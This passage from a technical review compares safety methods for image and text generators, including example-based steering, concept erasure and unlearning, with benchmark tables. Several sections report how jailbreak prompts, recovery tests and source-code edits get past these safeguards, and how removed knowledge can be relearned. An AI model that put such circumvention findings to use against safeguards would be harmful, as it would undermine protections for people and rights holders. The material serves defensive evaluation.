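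Kim and colleagues make what they call a strong assumption about how the model itself moves pictures, but it still seems too weak to support their conclusion. It allows for a model that moves allowed pictures back towards the boundary. With such a model, the effect of an early push would fade, and a later push would work better.

The experiments with Safety-Guided Flow are better evidence. The researchers applied guidance during different parts of generation and measured how much nudity remained. Guidance in the first 20% or 40% of the process worked best, even when they kept the total amount of guidance the same. Moving a fixed period of guidance to later steps made it less effective.

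### Nudity and other categories

For nudity, Kim and colleagues used 515 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from I2P prompts. They tested the method on three sets of adversarial prompts. One set, MMA-Diffusion, produces nudes without explicit words, which makes it hard for word-based methods. On this set, Safe Denoiser alone reduced the harmful output rate from 96.2% to 63.3%, about as much as SAFREE (60.1%). The table shows the rates, in per cent, for combinations of the methods.

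| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 |
| SLD with Safe Denoiser | 35.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| SLD with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 |
| SAFREE with Safe Denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 |

Examples improved the results in every case, so they seem to provide information that the words do not. But the test favoured this approach, because the examples came from the generator being tested, and the same detector, NudeNet, both selected the examples and scored the results. The program may have learned to avoid what NudeNet recognises as nudity more than nudity itself.

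A later comparison supports this doubt. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a vision-language model as the judge, which sorted pictures into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant to the prompt. The next table gives the percentage judged fully unsafe. P4DN is another set of adversarial prompts.

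| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4DN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 33.1 | 50.6 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| SAFREE | 4.9 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| SAFREE with Safe Denoiser | 4.2 | 12.7 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 2.8 | 7.6 | 18.6 | 25.8 |

Here, Safe Denoiser made SAFREE slightly worse on three of the four sets, and Safety-Guided Flow gave small improvements on three. Kil and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may not have found the best settings for the others. They also used a different sampling procedure. Still, the safeguards' benefit nearly disappeared with a new judge and sampler, so an operator would need to test them before installing them.

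The results for broader categories are mixed too. Kim and colleagues used 3,000 pictures covering seven kinds of harm as a single negation set and tested it on 10,000 prompts from the CoPro collection. They used the Q16 classifier to estimate the probability that each generated picture was inappropriate, then averaged the results. Safe Denoiser alone lowered the scores in all seven categories and reduced the average from 0.223 to 0.187. Adding it to SAFREE reduced the average from 0.153 to 0.144, but the scores rose in two categories, illegal activity (from 0.144 to 0.161) and shocking content (from 0.150 to 0.159). The scores for sexual content are not very informative, because Q16 was not designed to detect it.

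Steering away from examples can also damage allowed pictures. Kim and colleagues tested Safe Denoiser by using photographs of chihuahuas to stop an image generator from drawing that breed. The share of the generator's chihuahuas that a classifier recognised fell from 68% to zero, but the classifier's accuracy on the other 999 kinds of picture also fell, from 76% to 14%. With sparse repellency, that accuracy fell to 1%. Safe Denoiser had no similarity threshold in this test, so it corrected pictures that looked nothing like a chihuahua. It did much less damage with text prompts, where it used a threshold, and its pictures for ordinary prompts scored about as well as SAFREE's.

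### Dangerous text and lost refusals

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* adapts the identity to language models that start with a row of blank tokens, which take the place of noise, and fill them in over many steps. At each step, the program compares the unfinished text with each example text in the negation set and, at each position, lowers the probabilities of the tokens that the closest examples have there.

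The exact formula gives an example no weight if it differs from the draft in even one filled-in token. Since the model is writing a new text, every example would soon have no weight. The researchers therefore give mismatches a small weight and average the score over the length of the text. They say the resulting method, SAD, is "not a safety certificate".

They tested SAD on prompts that tend to lead to toxic text and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the outputs. They compared three negation sets, one of which came from the same collection as the prompts. The table shows the percentage of hazardous outputs.

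| Negation set | MDLM | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 19.8 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (same source as the prompts) | 32.6 | 14.8 |
| ToxiGen | 32.8 | 17.6 |
| BeaverTails | 33.4 | 16.0 |

The matching set worked best for both models, but for MDLM the results from the three sets were within a percentage point of one another. Most of the hazardous outputs remained even in the best result.

More examples help only up to a point. In a separate test, the researchers changed the number of examples and got these percentages of hazardous outputs:

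| Examples | MDLM | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 18.6 |
| 500 | 33.0 | 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 31.2 | 14.6 |
| 5,000 | 32.8 | 16.2 |

The researchers think that beyond about 1,000 examples, irrelevant ones dilute the influence of relevant ones. The variety of examples probably matters as much as the number, since 1,000 versions of one insult would represent much less of a category than 1,000 different insults. The researchers did not control for such repetition. For images, Kim and colleagues found that results improved steadily as the number of nudity examples rose from 200 to 500.

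Surprisingly, SAD can make models that have learned to refuse dangerous requests refuse far less often. One version of LLaDA refused 87.4% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, but only 6.6% with SAD. One judge counted 4.6% of the answers as successful attacks without SAD and 4.2% with it, so the model had apparently replaced most refusals with harmless answers.

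Llama Guard's results were less reassuring. In a test that combined SAD with another safeguard on a different set of harmful prompts, it classified 11.8% of answers as unsafe, compared with 4.6% without SAD. The researchers suspect that the change of style affected its classifications, but they accept that some answers may really have been worse. Operators who rely on refusals as a safeguard should not assume that a model will still refuse harmful requests when it is steered this way.

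SAD also gave uneven protection against attacks designed for text diffusion models. It reduced the success rate of one attack, PAD, from 43.6% to 29.0% on another version of LLaDA, but reduced that of DIJA only from 64.3% to 62.8%. In DIJA, the attacker puts harmful text around the blanks, and SAD can change only what the model writes in them.

### Copies of works

A copy is close to its original by definition, so example-based steering should work better for works than for categories.

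To test this, Kim and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 2.1 memorize pictures by training it further on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs. They then used those photographs as the negation set for Safety-Guided Flow. They measured how similar the generated pictures were to the training photographs and reported the 95th percentile, the level that only the most similar 5% of outputs exceeded.

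| Setting | 95th percentile of similarity | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.437 | 41.19 |
| Guidance only in the early steps | 0.328 | 32.44 |
| Guidance in all steps | 0.317 | 43.07 |

FID compares the quality and variety of generated pictures with those of real ones. Early guidance reduced copying and improved this score, perhaps because a generator that copies less produces more varied pictures. But a percentile does not show how many copies remained, which matters to a photographer whose picture is among the closest 1%.

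Continuing the guidance to the end reduced similarity slightly more but made the pictures worse. In the nudity experiment, by contrast, early guidance was the most effective. The difference fits the finding by Dodson and colleagues, described earlier, that copying depends mainly on what the network does at middle noise levels. Guidance that ends before those levels may prevent a nude image but still allow a copy.

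The text experiments gave similar results. The researchers trained MDLM on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 90% of training passages and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. The overlap was 18.59% without a safeguard and fell to about 16% with SAD at its highest strength. At the higher strengths, stopping the guidance later consistently reduced the overlap.

In another test, the researchers blanked out part of a passage and let the model try up to 10,000 times to restore it exactly. With a random 10% of the tokens missing, the share of passages that the model could restore with a probability of at least one-half fell from 62.2% without SAD to 11.0% with it. With 5% missing, the share fell only from 99.8% to 81.5%, and with 3% missing, the model could restore every passage with or without SAD.

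These results are weaker evidence than they seem about whether SAD prevents copying of a book in the negation set, which is what an author would want to know. The researchers drew that set at random from the training data, and they also drew the test passages at random. If the two draws were independent, most of the test passages were probably not in the set.

SAD also compares texts position by position, so if a copied sentence began one word later in the draft than in the stored example, nearly every token would fail to match. The n-gram and longest-match detectors described earlier do not have this problem.

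A large register of works would also be a problem for Safe Denoiser. Its weight is the average similarity to all N examples, so if a draft strongly resembles one work and none of the others, the weight is about 1/N of the similarity to that work. The operator can compensate by raising η when there are 500 works, but with a million, the same η would have to suit both a draft that copies one picture and a draft that slightly resembles thousands. Sparse repellency adds the pushes from individual works instead of averaging them, so distant works do not weaken the protection of a near one.

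GUARD, described earlier, doesn't need a register, but examples are more useful when the operator wants to protect some works but not others, such as those the company has licensed.

### People in new poses

Nobody has shown that steering away from photographs of a person protects that person's likeness. Kim and colleagues' main experiment with faces used a portrait generator that takes no text prompts. They put 1,000 pictures of women in the negation set, and the share of generated faces that a classifier labelled female fell from 64.0% to 55.6%. Sparse repellency reduced it further, to 53.1%, but made the pictures noticeably worse. The researchers presented steering away from pictures of women as a way to reduce a bias in the generator. Because the experiment targeted a whole category, it doesn't show whether the generator can avoid one particular woman while still drawing others.

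The Safe Denoiser experiment with the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, which Stable Diffusion had memorized, came closer to a person-level test. Using ten reference pictures from the internet, Safe Denoiser produced a new picture that kept features such as hair colour or clothing. This is a good result if the aim is to avoid copying the photograph. However, the experiment did not measure whether the new picture was still recognisable as Lotz, which it must not be if the aim is to avoid depicting her.

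Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting privacy remains difficult, partly because the field lacks standard measures. Researchers could develop one by generating pictures from prompts containing a person's name, then using face recognition to count how many match photographs of that person that were not in the negation set.

Steering away from photographs of a person would probably work poorly, because a recognisable likeness can be far from every training image, as Stable Diffusion's picture of Barack Obama showed. A shield large enough to cover that picture would probably also cover many pictures of other people with similar suits and backgrounds. Adding photographs to the negation set would help only if one of them had a similar pose, lighting and composition to the generated picture.

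These programs may also intervene too early to prevent a recognisable face. They act when the picture has a rough layout but few details, whereas a viewer recognises a face largely by details that appear later. By then, Safe Denoiser has either stopped or would damage the picture by continuing.

To respect consent, the operator would also have to choose the negation set for each request. For example, the set would have to include an actor's photographs for an advert the actor refuses and leave them out for one the actor agrees to.

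### Comparing features

One way to handle new poses is to compare meaning or content instead of exact positions. Researchers have tried this for categories, using either a network's internal activations or embeddings from a separate network.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a comparison to SAD. Its October 2026 method, SADDER, starts with pairs of harmful and safe answers to the same prompts and averages the model's internal numbers for each kind of answer. While the model writes, SADDER applies SAD's correction only at positions where the internal numbers are closer to the harmful average than to the safe one. It uses features only to choose where to apply the correction, which the examples still determine.

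The table shows SADDER's results on LLaDA. Perplexity is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, so a large increase on harmless prompts suggests that the writing became less natural.

| Method | Toxicity prompts, unsafe % | BeaverTails prompts, unsafe % | Perplexity on harmless prompts, toxicity setting | Perplexity on harmless prompts, BeaverTails setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
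| No safeguard | 38.6 | 38.6 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| SAD | 32.4 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 47.1 |
| SADDER | 29.4 | 29.9 | 18.4 | 27.8 |
| Best of eight answers | 19.0 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

SADDER did less damage to harmless text than SAD did, but it was safer on only one of the two sets of prompts. On another model, Dream, SAD resulted in fewer unsafe outputs than SADDER on both sets. Generating eight answers and keeping the one with the best safety score was much safer than either method, but it took eight times as many model runs. An operator with enough computing power might reasonably choose this approach instead.

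Selecting positions can also reduce excessive refusals. On Dream, SADDER lowered the refusal rate for safe prompts from 55.5% to 41.1%. A version that began with ordinary SAD lowered it to 17.9%, but the share of harmful answers to unsafe prompts rose from 0% to 6.9%. SAD alone slightly increased the refusal rate in this test, to 58.0%, so its effect on refusals seems to depend on the prompts and settings. Yusuf and colleagues also state that neither SAD's implementation nor their own has a theoretical safety guarantee.

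For images, Kil and colleagues sort harmful examples into groups such as "naked body" and "sexual acts". Each group has words, pictures and a safe alternative, such as "clothed person". The program uses CLIP embeddings of the words and pictures to find the parts of the developing image that match each group, then steers only those parts away from the harmful words and towards the safe ones. Steering begins once the direction of generation is close enough to the harmful category.

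Kil and colleagues tested their method on prompts from seven harmful categories. Their judge found an average of 73.6% of the generated pictures safe or only partly unsafe, compared with 57.6% for SAFREE combined with Safe Denoiser. When they removed the example pictures and used only words, the average fell to 65.0%. The drop was largest for self-harm, from 58.3% to 35.0%. Example pictures can thus help identify harmful content that a prompt only implies, even if they look quite different from the output.

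The method also worked when handling all seven categories at once, averaging 73.1%. In the same comparison, SAFREE fell from 54.5% to 41.9%, and adding Safe Denoiser raised it to 50.0%. Examples may therefore reduce the conflicts between categories that affect word-based steering.

These experiments support feature comparison for categories, but not yet for works or people. CLIP can detect that two photographs both show a woman with an umbrella, but copyright usually allows that kind of similarity. A face embedding would be a better way to compare people, but it needs a reasonably clear face, and the estimated image may still be too blurred when steering is most effective. In Kil and colleagues' method, the direction of the correction also comes from words, so it would have trouble with a private person whose name the model can't link to them. It would also need a safe alternative to steer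 towards, and "someone else" may be too vague.

### Generators that need only a few steps

Most of the image experiments used generators that take dozens of steps. Some newer generators have been retrained to produce a picture in one to four steps, which leaves few chances to steer. Safe Denoiser's early period contains 11 steps of a 50-step process. If there were only four equally spaced steps, just the first would fall within that period, so a single correction would have to replace 11 small ones. A stronger correction might work, but it could also overshoot, as in the example with double the weight.

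The identity removes forbidden pictures from a blurred average of all the pictures that could lie behind the noise. A one-step generator poses a deeper problem because it is trained to produce a sharp picture directly and does not compute this average. If its output is a nude, subtracting a weighted average of other nudes will not turn it into a picture of someone in clothes.

Steering can still work with fewer steps. Kil and colleagues' method did at least as well with ten steps as the other steering methods in their comparison did with 50. With only one or two steps, an operator would probably do better to check the finished picture and generate another if necessary, since each attempt takes little time.

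## Removing works, categories and people from a trained model

Steering works only while the steering program is running. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without that program. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Six-CD* that users can also disable a detector by editing the source code. Some developers therefore change the weights so that every copy of the model includes the safeguard. Researchers call this machine unlearning or, when the target is a subject or style, concept erasure.

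### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers call unlearning: removal, which eliminates the effect of certain training examples on the weights, and suppression, which stops certain content from appearing in the outputs. A method can achieve either goal without achieving the other.

The surest way to remove an example from a model is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This is extremely expensive for a large model, and thousands of people might request removals. Even if a company handled the requests in batches, it would have to retrain the model many times. Developers can reduce the cost by training separate models on separate parts of the data, so that they only need to retrain the one that used the deleted example. Other methods adjust the finished weights and come with a proof that the result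 resembles a retrained model. But nearly all of these methods were designed for classifiers and do not transfer directly to generative models.

Even perfect removal may not change the outputs enough. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and still have a model that draws him, just as CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse. Removal requires a list of specific training examples, so it works best for single works. It is harder to apply to knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule, which may come from many documents, none of which contains all of it.

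Whether removal or suppression is the right goal depends on who is asking. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, with exceptions. Experts still disagree about whether this right extends to models trained on the data. If it does, the person may want removal even if the model never mentions them. An actor who objects to fake adverts mainly needs suppression. For illegal training material such as child sexual abuse images, Bogen and colleagues think removal may be necessary but would not be sufficient.

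Most of the methods in this section change the model's weights, but researchers judge them by its outputs, which makes them closer to suppression than to removal.

### Pruning a memorized image

If a model stored each memorized photograph in a few weights, a developer could delete those weights without changing the rest. Two methods from 2024 rely on this idea. NeMo gives the model a caption that leads to a memorized image and looks for neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly. It then tests how much each neuron contributes to the copying and switches off those responsible. The other method adapts Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal that reaches it, then sets the highest-scoring 1% to zero.

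In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning deletes a memorized image from the model or only stops its caption from producing it. They gave the pruned models the original captions and then other inputs. They counted an image as still memorized if at least one of ten outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.7. The table shows the percentage of images still memorized.

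| Model and method | Original caption | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0 | 72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0 | 53 |

Without pruning, the original captions reproduced 98% of the images on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The test with other inputs reproduced at most 2% of images that the model had not memorized, so those inputs were not simply forcing it to draw whatever the researchers wanted. Pruning had mostly stopped the captions from producing the memorized images, but other inputs could still produce them.

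Pruning fails because different inputs can produce the same image through different weights. When the researchers ran Wanda on pairs of such inputs, the weights it selected for each input overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. The overlap was about the same for captions of entirely different images. Deleting 10% of the weights instead of 1% removed the images but badly damaged the model.

Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they retrained all the weights. For each image, they collected many inputs that reproduced it and trained the model to respond to them with substitutes that had similar content but different details. They used several substitutes per image so that the model would not memorize a new one, and added ordinary pictures to preserve its other abilities. Afterwards, their test reproduced 2% of the images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and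 overall image quality did not fall. The true rates may be higher, because the test used the same kind of input as the training.

Concept erasure did almost nothing to stop the model from reproducing individual images. In the test, the model still reproduced 98% of them after ESD and 97% after concept ablation, two well-known erasure methods. These methods change how the model responds to a few words, so the images can still be produced in other ways.

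This matters in countries that treat a memorized work inside a model as a copy. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a pruned model that still reproduces a photograph would probably still contain a copy of it.

### Filtering add-on files

Websites that host LoRA add-on files receive only the file, so they don't know which pictures its maker trained it on. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that needs neither the pictures nor further training.

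A LoRA changes each of the generator's weight matrices by adding a matrix ΔW. The filter splits this change into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ, produces one output direction uᵢ and has a strength σᵢ. The filter then measures how far these directions lie within the K most important input and output directions of the generator's own matrix:

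aᵢ = ‖P_L uᵢ‖² · ‖P_R vᵢ‖²,

where P_L and P_R project onto those output and input directions. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, random directions would score K²/(mn) on average. The strict version of the filter deletes every part that scores lower. Yu and colleagues reason that a LoRA learns a general style by reusing what the generator already knows, whereas memorizing one picture requires unusual directions.

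The researchers tested this on LoRAs trained with 50 pictures repeated 50 times each. For faces, the strict filter lowered the average SSCD similarity to the repeated pictures from 0.93 to 0.44 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.84 to 0.67 on the larger SDXL. For artworks, it fell from 0.83 to 0.49 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.79 to 0.52 on SDXL. Many outputs must still have been close to 0.5, the usual threshold for a template copy. The researchers did not report testing the filter with other inputs, the kind of test that pruning failed.

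Yu and colleagues also filtered 20 real LoRAs of cartoon characters, celebrities and protected styles. Ten people compared the results with those of four other methods, and the filter ranked first at suppressing the copyrighted content for all 20. However, in the example they describe, a toy version of the cartoon hero Goku, the output became a visibly different character. A studio might welcome that, but it suggests that the filter removes some of what a LoRA is meant to add to a model as well as copies of individual pictures.

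### Replacing a concept with a substitute

For categories, styles and people, most methods link the concept's name to something else. Concept ablation trains the network to respond to "Van Gogh painting" roughly as it would to "painting". ESD builds a negative prompt into the weights. It trains the network's prediction for the concept to match

ε_∅ − η(ε_c − ε_∅),

where ε_c and ε_∅ are the original network's predictions with and without the concept's name, and η sets the strength. Unified concept editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that one name has the effect of another while a list of other names keeps its usual effect. This took less than a minute in one comparison, whereas ESD took 106 minutes.

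*VisualErase*, from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses pictures as well as names. It starts from pairs of pictures, each made up of a picture with the concept and an edited copy without it. To remove Taylor Swift, the researchers replaced her face in 50 pictures with that of an invented person, keeping the pose, clothing and scene. To remove nudity, they added clothes to people in 109 pictures, and to remove Van Gogh's style, they made ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures.

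Let z be the original picture and z′ the edited one, both in the compressed form that the generator uses. Training mixes the original with noise ε to get z_t = αz + σε, where α and σ are the shares of picture and noise. If the network predicts the noise ε̂, its estimate of the clean picture is (z_t − σε̂)/α. The researchers want this estimate to equal z′. Solving for the prediction gives the target

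ε* = (z_t − αz′)/σ = ε + (α/σ)(z − z′).

The target is the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so the network learns to remove the concept as if it were noise. Where the pictures are identical, the target is the ordinary one. The full training objective is

L = ½‖ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε*‖² + ½‖ε_θ(z_t, ∅) − ε*‖² + ‖ε_θ(z′_t, r) − ε₀(z′_t, r)‖².

Here ε_θ is the network being trained, ε₀ is the original network, c is the caption, ∅ is an empty prompt and z′_t is the edited picture mixed with noise. The first term redirects generation when the prompt contains the caption, and the second does the same when the prompt is empty. The third trains the network to match the original network's output on the edited pictures, with r chosen at random between the caption and the empty prompt.

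The second term made the most difference. The most demanding recovery test brought back Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when only the first term was used, and in none when both were. Leaving out the third term made ordinary pictures noticeably worse.

The researchers ran seven recovery tests on each model. The table shows the highest success rate, in per cent, for each target.

| Model | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift | Nudity |
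|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96 | 100 | 70.5 |
| ESD | 60 | 98 | 46.5 |
| STEREO (2025) | 46 | 94 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 8 | 0.1 |

STEREO had reduced all three to zero with ordinary prompts, so its high rates here show how much testing with such prompts can miss. The 8% for VisualErase is four pictures out of 50, and the researchers think the face detector was wrong about all four. But they tested only one artist and one celebrity, on a generator from 2022, and they developed the most demanding test themselves.

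### Comparing kinds of harm

Two benchmarks from 2024 tested the same methods on works, categories and people. They are old but remain the most direct comparisons.

For *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), Moon, Lee and colleagues tried to remove 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still contained the concept.

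| Method | Celebrities | Intellectual property | Styles | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (steering) | 1.2 | 34.9 | 21.3 | 33.9 |
| Concept ablation | 2.2 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 34.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 60.3 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 | 16.3 | 19.9 | 32.7 |
| Receler | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 5.0 | 19.6 | 34.4 |

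On average, the seven methods left 2% of celebrities, 14% of intellectual property, 22% of styles and 38% of unsafe content. A face detector checked for celebrities, and the Q16 classifier, which also flags some harmless pictures, checked for unsafe content. A general vision-language model that was right about 83% of the time checked for intellectual property and styles. The gap between celebrities and unsafe content is too large to be measurement error, but smaller differences may be.

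Ren and colleagues tested ten methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They call harm and nudity "general" concepts, because these concern every user, and call people, characters, objects and art styles "specific". These are some of their detection rates in per cent, with averages for all ten methods. Art styles are missing because the researchers measured them with a similarity score instead.

| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters | Objects |
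|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 81.0 | 94.1 | 97.0 | 93.4 |
| ESD | 50.7 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| UCE | 53.6 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| MACE | 27.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| SDD | 20.2 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 17.4 |
| SEGA (steering) | 16.9 | 53.6 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Average of all ten | 47.1 | 38.7 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 36.8 |

They conclude that general concepts, such as violence, are harder to remove than specific celebrities and characters, and advise developers to treat the two groups separately. They explain that most methods accept only a few words as a description of the target, which is enough to name a celebrity but not to cover the countless ways a prompt can imply violence. Methods that worked well on celebrities also tended to work well on characters (a correlation of 0.94).

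The averages support this for harm, but less clearly for nudity, which was hardly more difficult to remove than everyday objects and which MACE and SDD nearly eliminated. Ren and colleagues' harm category is broader, covering violence, hate, suicide and humiliation, so the breadth of a concept may matter more than whether it is general or specific.

The strongest recovery test in *VisualErase* brought back Taylor Swift in 98% of cases after ESD, but nudity in only 46.5%. Celebrities may seem easy to remove because ordinary prompts use their names, and breaking the link between a name and a face is easier than removing the face. Moon and colleagues' less demanding robustness test recovered celebrities less than 5% of the time.

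Changing the weights has a clear advantage over steering with words when many characters must be removed at once. When Ren and colleagues removed 100 copyrighted characters together, UCE, which edits the weights, left them in 0.75% of pictures, compared with 75% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 81% for a negative prompt. Both steering methods had to put all 100 names into one prompt, which was more than the text encoder could handle.

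### Newer generators

The pattern in *Six-CD* held only partly on Stable Diffusion 3. As expected, ESD lowered the rate for celebrities from 98% to 39% and barely changed the rate for harm. But it had no effect on copyrighted characters, which still appeared in every picture.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), presents CeFlune, which compares how each layer responds to the concept's name and to an empty prompt, then retrains only the layers that respond differently. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, by Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), presents a method that works without changing the weights. It subtracts the model's internal numbers for an unwanted concept from those for a safe one, and adds the difference while the model generates a picture. The table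 shows detection rates before and after each method, in per cent.

| Method | Generator | Nudity | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | Stable Diffusion 3 | 47.5 → 9.0 | not measured |
| Semantic steering | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 73.9 → 22.0 | 60.2 → 2.0 |
| Semantic steering | FLUX.1 | 35.9 → 2.3 | 61.3 → 1.4 |
| ESD | FLUX.1 | 35.9 → 23.9 | 61.3 → 5.9 |
| Concept ablation | FLUX.1 | 35.9 → 4.4 | 61.3 → 19.2 |

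With semantic steering, the gap between nudity and celebrities was still large on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but almost disappeared on FLUX.1. Concept ablation reversed the gap. CeFlune reduced Van Gogh's style from 67.5% to 1.0% but left nudity at 9%, so nudity was still harder to remove than a style. Some of that 9% may be harmless, because the detector also counted bare feet, bellies and armpits.

*Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removes concepts from Z-Image Turbo, a model that processes words and pictures with the same weights. Ordinary concept erasure made this model produce only noise. Z-Erase applies its changes only when the weights process words. At each training step, it also limits how much the erasure can alter pictures that should stay the same.

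Across 4,703 prompts, Z-Erase reduced detections of nudity from 649 to 161 and of violence from 1,086 to 324. For celebrities, a recognition score fell from 33.9% to 23.5%, and for artists' styles from 33.6% to 26.1%. The score was low even for the unedited model, so it is a poor measure of whether the person was still recognisable, and the smaller drops are weak evidence that celebrities and styles are harder to remove than nudity. In tests, adversarial prompts for nudity succeeded 25% to 43% of the time with Z-Erase, compared with 82% to 97% without it.

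So nudity is no longer reliably harder to remove than a celebrity. These studies provide less evidence about broad harm, the most difficult category in *Six-CD*, because only Z-Erase measured anything similar.

### What else the model loses

A model should still be able to draw the same subject after a single photograph is removed. Kowalczuk and colleagues encourage this by using substitutes that keep the photograph's content and style. But they checked for damage with a score averaged over a large set of ordinary pictures, which could hide the loss of a few pictures similar to the removed one.

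Removing a cartoon character from a model can make it worse at drawing everyday objects. Moon and colleagues removed Pikachu, who is yellow, and then asked for ten pictures each of related things. The unedited model drew a recognisable banana eight times and a recognisable lemon nine times. After removal with ESD, it managed two bananas and three lemons, and with Receler, one of each. With MACE, it drew bananas in the wrong colour. Receler also left the model unable to draw Mickey Mouse at all, which would be a problem for a customer with a licence from Disney.

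Categories have more legitimate related concepts than works or people do, and removing a category can damage the model's ability to draw them. To measure this damage, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words closest to each target and checked whether the model could still draw them. When the target was unsafe content, the share of correct pictures fell from 61% to 12% with ESD and 13% with MACE. With UCE it fell only to 57%, but UCE removed almost none of the unsafe content. An operator who wants the service to keep working for anatomy teachers would need to separately test the requests those teachers make.

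Removal can also stop a model from producing the permitted part of a request. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake. After SDD removed Iron Man, the fireworks were missing from the image too.

Removing some people from a model can make it worse at drawing others. Ren and colleagues removed one, ten or 50 celebrities and tested how well the model still drew 44 others. Removing one did little harm to the others, except with ESD. Removing ten with either ESD or UCE made the model much worse at drawing the others. When 50 were removed, the only methods that preserved the others well were poor at removing the targets. With Z-Erase, the score for 50 celebrities it was supposed to keep also fell by 3.9 points, more than a third of the fall for the 50 it was supposed to remove.

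Editing how the model responds to "Taylor Swift" may also change how it responds to other Taylors. An edit that affects only the name should pose less risk to people who merely look like her, but it also leaves her face recoverable.

Editing a model's weights also cannot allow an actor's face in an advert the actor has agreed to while blocking it in others. To allow the agreed advert, the company would have to keep an unedited model for authorised customers or train the edited model on the face again.

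### Books, dangerous knowledge and personal facts in language models

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a version of Meta's Llama 2. They replaced distinctive terms with generic ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and recorded how the model would continue the altered text. They then trained it to continue the original text in the same way. The training took about one hour on a single graphics processor and hardly affected the model's general abilities.

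The researchers reported that the model could no longer recall the Harry Potter books, but in *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) got it to refer to them repeatedly in fewer than a dozen attempts. In one answer, the model traced "muggle" to the series but attributed the series to Terry Pratchett, so it had lost some facts about the books but not all of them.

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods for removing books and news articles from a trained model. Most reduced word-for-word copying, but they often made the model worse at other tasks and handled successive removal requests poorly. A company with thousands of authors to satisfy would receive many such requests over time.

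*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. RMU trains the model so that its internal activations point in a fixed random direction when it reads hazardous text, which disrupts its answers, and stay as they were when it reads ordinary text. On four-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, the score of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only one point, but it lost a lot of legitimate knowledge about virology and computer security.

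Later in 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that most of the dangerous knowledge could still be recovered after unlearning. Filtering the data before training seems to last longer. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as well as models treated after training.

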